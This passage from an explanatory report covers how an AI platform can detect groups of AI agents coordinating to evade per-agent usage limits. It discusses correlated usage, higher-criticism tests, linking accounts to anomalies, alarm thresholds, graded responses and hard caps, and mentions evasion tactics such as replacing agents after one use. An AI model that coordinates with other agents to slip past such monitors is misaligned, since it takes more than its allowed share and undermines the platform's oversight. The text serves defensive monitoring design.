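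A correlation of 0.01 is not unusually high. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives 0.01 to 0.10 as the typical range for learners at the same teaching site. Medical researchers face the same limit when they assign whole groups of patients to a treatment. According to *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, a trial with five groups per treatment and a correlation within groups above 0.079 cannot have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.5, however many patients each group has.

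Such a trial needs more groups, and a platform can similarly use more days of data. If the shared fluctuations are unrelated from one day to the next, using two days raises the z-score of the 200 agents from 4.1 to 5.8.

### Why this matters for copies of one model

Copies of one model can be busy at the same time for many reasons. For example, an update might make every copy check its work twice, or a search engine might fail and make them all repeat their requests.

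*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how often copies of one model made the same mistakes on a set of questions. The correlation between their errors was about 0.7, so ten copies were as informative as 1.4 independent forecasters, and 40 copies were barely more informative than ten. Agents running on different models still had a correlation of 0.4. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were about as informative as two independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not have raised that above about 2.6.

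These studies measured correlations in answers, not usage, so a platform can't put them into the formula. But if the correlation in usage were even 0.01, a seventieth of the 0.7 for mistakes, the alarm in the example would have less than a 50% chance of detecting any group.

The platform can remove some of the correlation by comparing agents with each other. If all 10,000 agents share the same fluctuations, it can subtract the other 9,800 agents' average score from the group's average, which brings the z-score back to about 7. This doesn't work if only the 200 agents received the update. The platform would then have to compare them with innocent agents that run the same version and do similar work, and there may not be enough of them.

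### Higher criticism

A platform can sometimes detect evasion without identifying the agents responsible. Suppose only 50 agents are evasive, but each sends 50 extra requests, which raises its average score by 2.5. The platform has not linked them, and the ordinary scores are again independent. The z-score of the total is 50 × 2.5 / 100 = 1.25, which is too low to notice.

The number of high scores is more revealing. Without evasion, about 13.5 of the 10,000 agents would score above 3, with a standard deviation of 3.7. With evasion, about 29 would, which is 4.2 standard deviations higher. But only about 15 of the 29 are evasive, and their scores don't show which ones. The other 35 evasive agents score below 3.

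Higher criticism is a test that makes this comparison at many cut-offs and uses the largest excess. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, developed it from an idea of the statistician John Tukey. In Tukey's story, a young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests are significant at the 5% level, until a colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. For *n* agents, the test calculates

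HC = largest value of √*n* × (*F* − *p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the share of innocent agents expected above a cut-off and *F* is the share of all agents actually above it.

Trying many cut-offs is also a kind of search, so it raises the alarm level. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, give simulated alarm levels for a version of higher criticism that ignores the most extreme scores. For about 10,000 agents and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the level is about 3.2, and the excess of 4.2 is well above it.

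The test would not help with the original 200 agents, whose extra requests raise the count by less than one standard deviation at every cut-off. Its theory covers groups smaller than √*n*, which is 100 here. For a group of *k* agents between about 10 and 100, the 2004 paper's results imply that the smallest detectable increase in score is roughly

√[2 ln(√*n* / *k*)].

For 50 agents this is 1.2, but the formula is accurate only for very large populations. Among 10,000 agents, an increase of 1.2 would be practically undetectable. The test worked well in Donoho and Jin's simulations with a million scores, 1,000 of which were about 2 too high.

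Correlation is a problem for this test too. When Khilar scored accounts in real chatbot traffic by what they asked about, higher criticism raised a false alarm in 7.5% of ordinary weeks instead of the intended 1% and detected almost none of the simulated distillation campaigns. According to the 2015 review, strong correlations can make the standard test unsatisfactory, but statisticians can adjust for correlations they know accurately.

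### From a suspicious total to suspects

A platform that knows something is wrong can look for agents that are repeatedly active when it happens. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, tested this with product reviews. Their method works as follows:

1. For each product and period, it measures how much the ratings differ from the product's usual ratings.
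2. It subtracts the difference that chance alone would produce, so ordinary periods score zero on average.
3. It gives the resulting score to every account that posted a review in that period.
4. It adds up each account's scores over time.

An innocent account collects positive and negative scores that tend to cancel. An account that often takes part in manipulation collects mostly positive ones.

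Guo and colleagues added simulated manipulation to historical Amazon reviews. When they attributed the same fake reviews to fewer accounts, each used more often, the method's AUC rose from 50%, no better than guessing, to 80%. In a stricter test against innocent accounts with exactly the same activity, where counting reviews would not have helped, the AUC was 74%.

An AI platform could score each hour's total usage in the same way. But the method works only if identities stay the same, so it would fail against a principal who uses each agent once and then replaces it.

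### Choosing the alarm level

The best alarm level depends on what the platform does when the alarm goes off. Suppose again that 200 evasive agents form one of a million candidate groups every day and that the correlation is 0.01. The platform accounts for the correlation when it calculates z-scores.

| Alarm level | False alarms per day | Chance of detecting the group each day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
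| 4.0 | 32 | 54% | 1.7% |
| 4.5 | 3.4 | 34% | 9% |
| 5.33 | 0.05 | 11% | 68% |

If the evasive group were active only one day in ten, the precision at the highest level would fall from 68% to 18%.

These figures rely on the far end of the bell curve, where real usage is least likely to match it. A safer method is to record the highest group score on each ordinary day and set the alarm at a level that only 5% of those days exceeded. The record then reflects whatever correlation the agents normally have.

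The record also goes out of date. When Khilar set alarm levels and never updated them, they produced false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of 1%. Updating the levels brought the rate down to about 2% for the best monitors, but a slow-growing campaign could then become part of the baseline. Khilar therefore recommends keeping an old copy of the baseline for comparison.

### Matching the response to the evidence

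A mild response can tolerate more false alarms. If a response prevents a loss of *b* when an alert is correct and costs *c* when it is false, it is worthwhile when

precision > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

The table applies this rule to four responses, with made-up costs for a group of 200 agents.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Loss prevented by a correct alarm | Lowest worthwhile precision |
|---|---|---|---|
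| Delay the agents' requests slightly | $2 | $200 | 1% |
| Ask the owners to confirm the activity | $20 | $500 | 4% |
| Send the case to a human reviewer | $50 | $750 | 6% |
| Suspend the agents | $5,000 | $1,000 | 83% |

On these figures, the best response is a delay at an alarm level of 4.0, confirmation at 4.5 and human review at 5.33. None of the three levels justifies suspension without further evidence.

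A delay doesn't require deciding whether an agent is guilty, and it ends by itself, though it can matter a lot to an agent trying to buy the last ticket. It has to be short because 32 false alarms a day could affect nearly half of the 10,000 agents.

Asking the owner for confirmation is most useful when the agents have coordinated without the owner's knowledge, because a dishonest owner can just confirm. Frequent requests would also annoy innocent customers, who might start to approve them without reading them.

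Human reviewers can check ownership records and instructions, which the usage scores leave out. Their time is limited, so the platform can send them only its strongest cases. Suspension stops the activity at once but could shut down an innocent customer's business. Khilar recommends human review before any enforcement.

Idowu and colleagues describe a similar range of responses for software that oversees other agents, including imposing rate limits, forcing the agents to randomise their behaviour and escalating to a human.

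A delay can also provide evidence. Khilar simulated slowing down a suspected group at random times to see whether its work moved to other accounts. The test caught every campaign that reassigned its work, but it also flagged a legitimate team with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time. It took twelve weeks and slowed down any innocent accounts in the group.

### A hard cap on the total

A platform can avoid these questions by capping the total number of requests from all agents. It counts every request and refuses any above, for example, 1,010,000 a day. It doesn't need to link agents, set an alarm or accuse anyone. The total can't exceed the cap, however many agents a principal creates.

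Correlation still affects where to set the cap. If the agents are independent, ordinary demand averages 1 million requests with a standard deviation of 2,000, so it would almost never reach the cap. If their demand has a pairwise correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation is about 20,000, and ordinary demand would exceed the cap on 31% of days. The platform would need a cap of about 1,050,000 to keep that below 1% of days.

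A cap loose enough for ordinary demand will usually let through the principal's 2,000 extra requests, which are a small part of the total. This may be acceptable if the platform only wants to protect its servers, but not if it wants to stop one customer from getting more than its share.

The cap also lets some users crowd out others. Suppose the 200 evasive agents each send 200 requests, the most they are allowed, while the other 9,800 send their usual 100. Demand is then 1,020,000, and with a cap of 1,010,000 the platform has to refuse 10,000 requests. If it refuses them at random, about 9,600 will come from innocent agents. If it serves requests in order of arrival, most of the refused requests will come from customers who start work late in the day.

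To share AI capacity more fairly, some systems track how much service each client has received, according to *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026). The paper warns that treating requests fairly does not guarantee fairness between agents, because an agent's task may involve many requests that depend on each other, so the delays add up. The system in *Token Latency Fairness* (2026) limits how much later each piece of a model's output can arrive than it would if the customer had the server to itself. The platform still has to decide whose requests to refuse when it reaches the cap.

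If the platform gives every agent an equal share, each agent gets 101 requests, and the principal with 200 agents gets 20,200. If the platform knew that one principal controlled all 200, and that each of the other 9,800 agents belonged to a different customer, it could give every customer about 103 requests.
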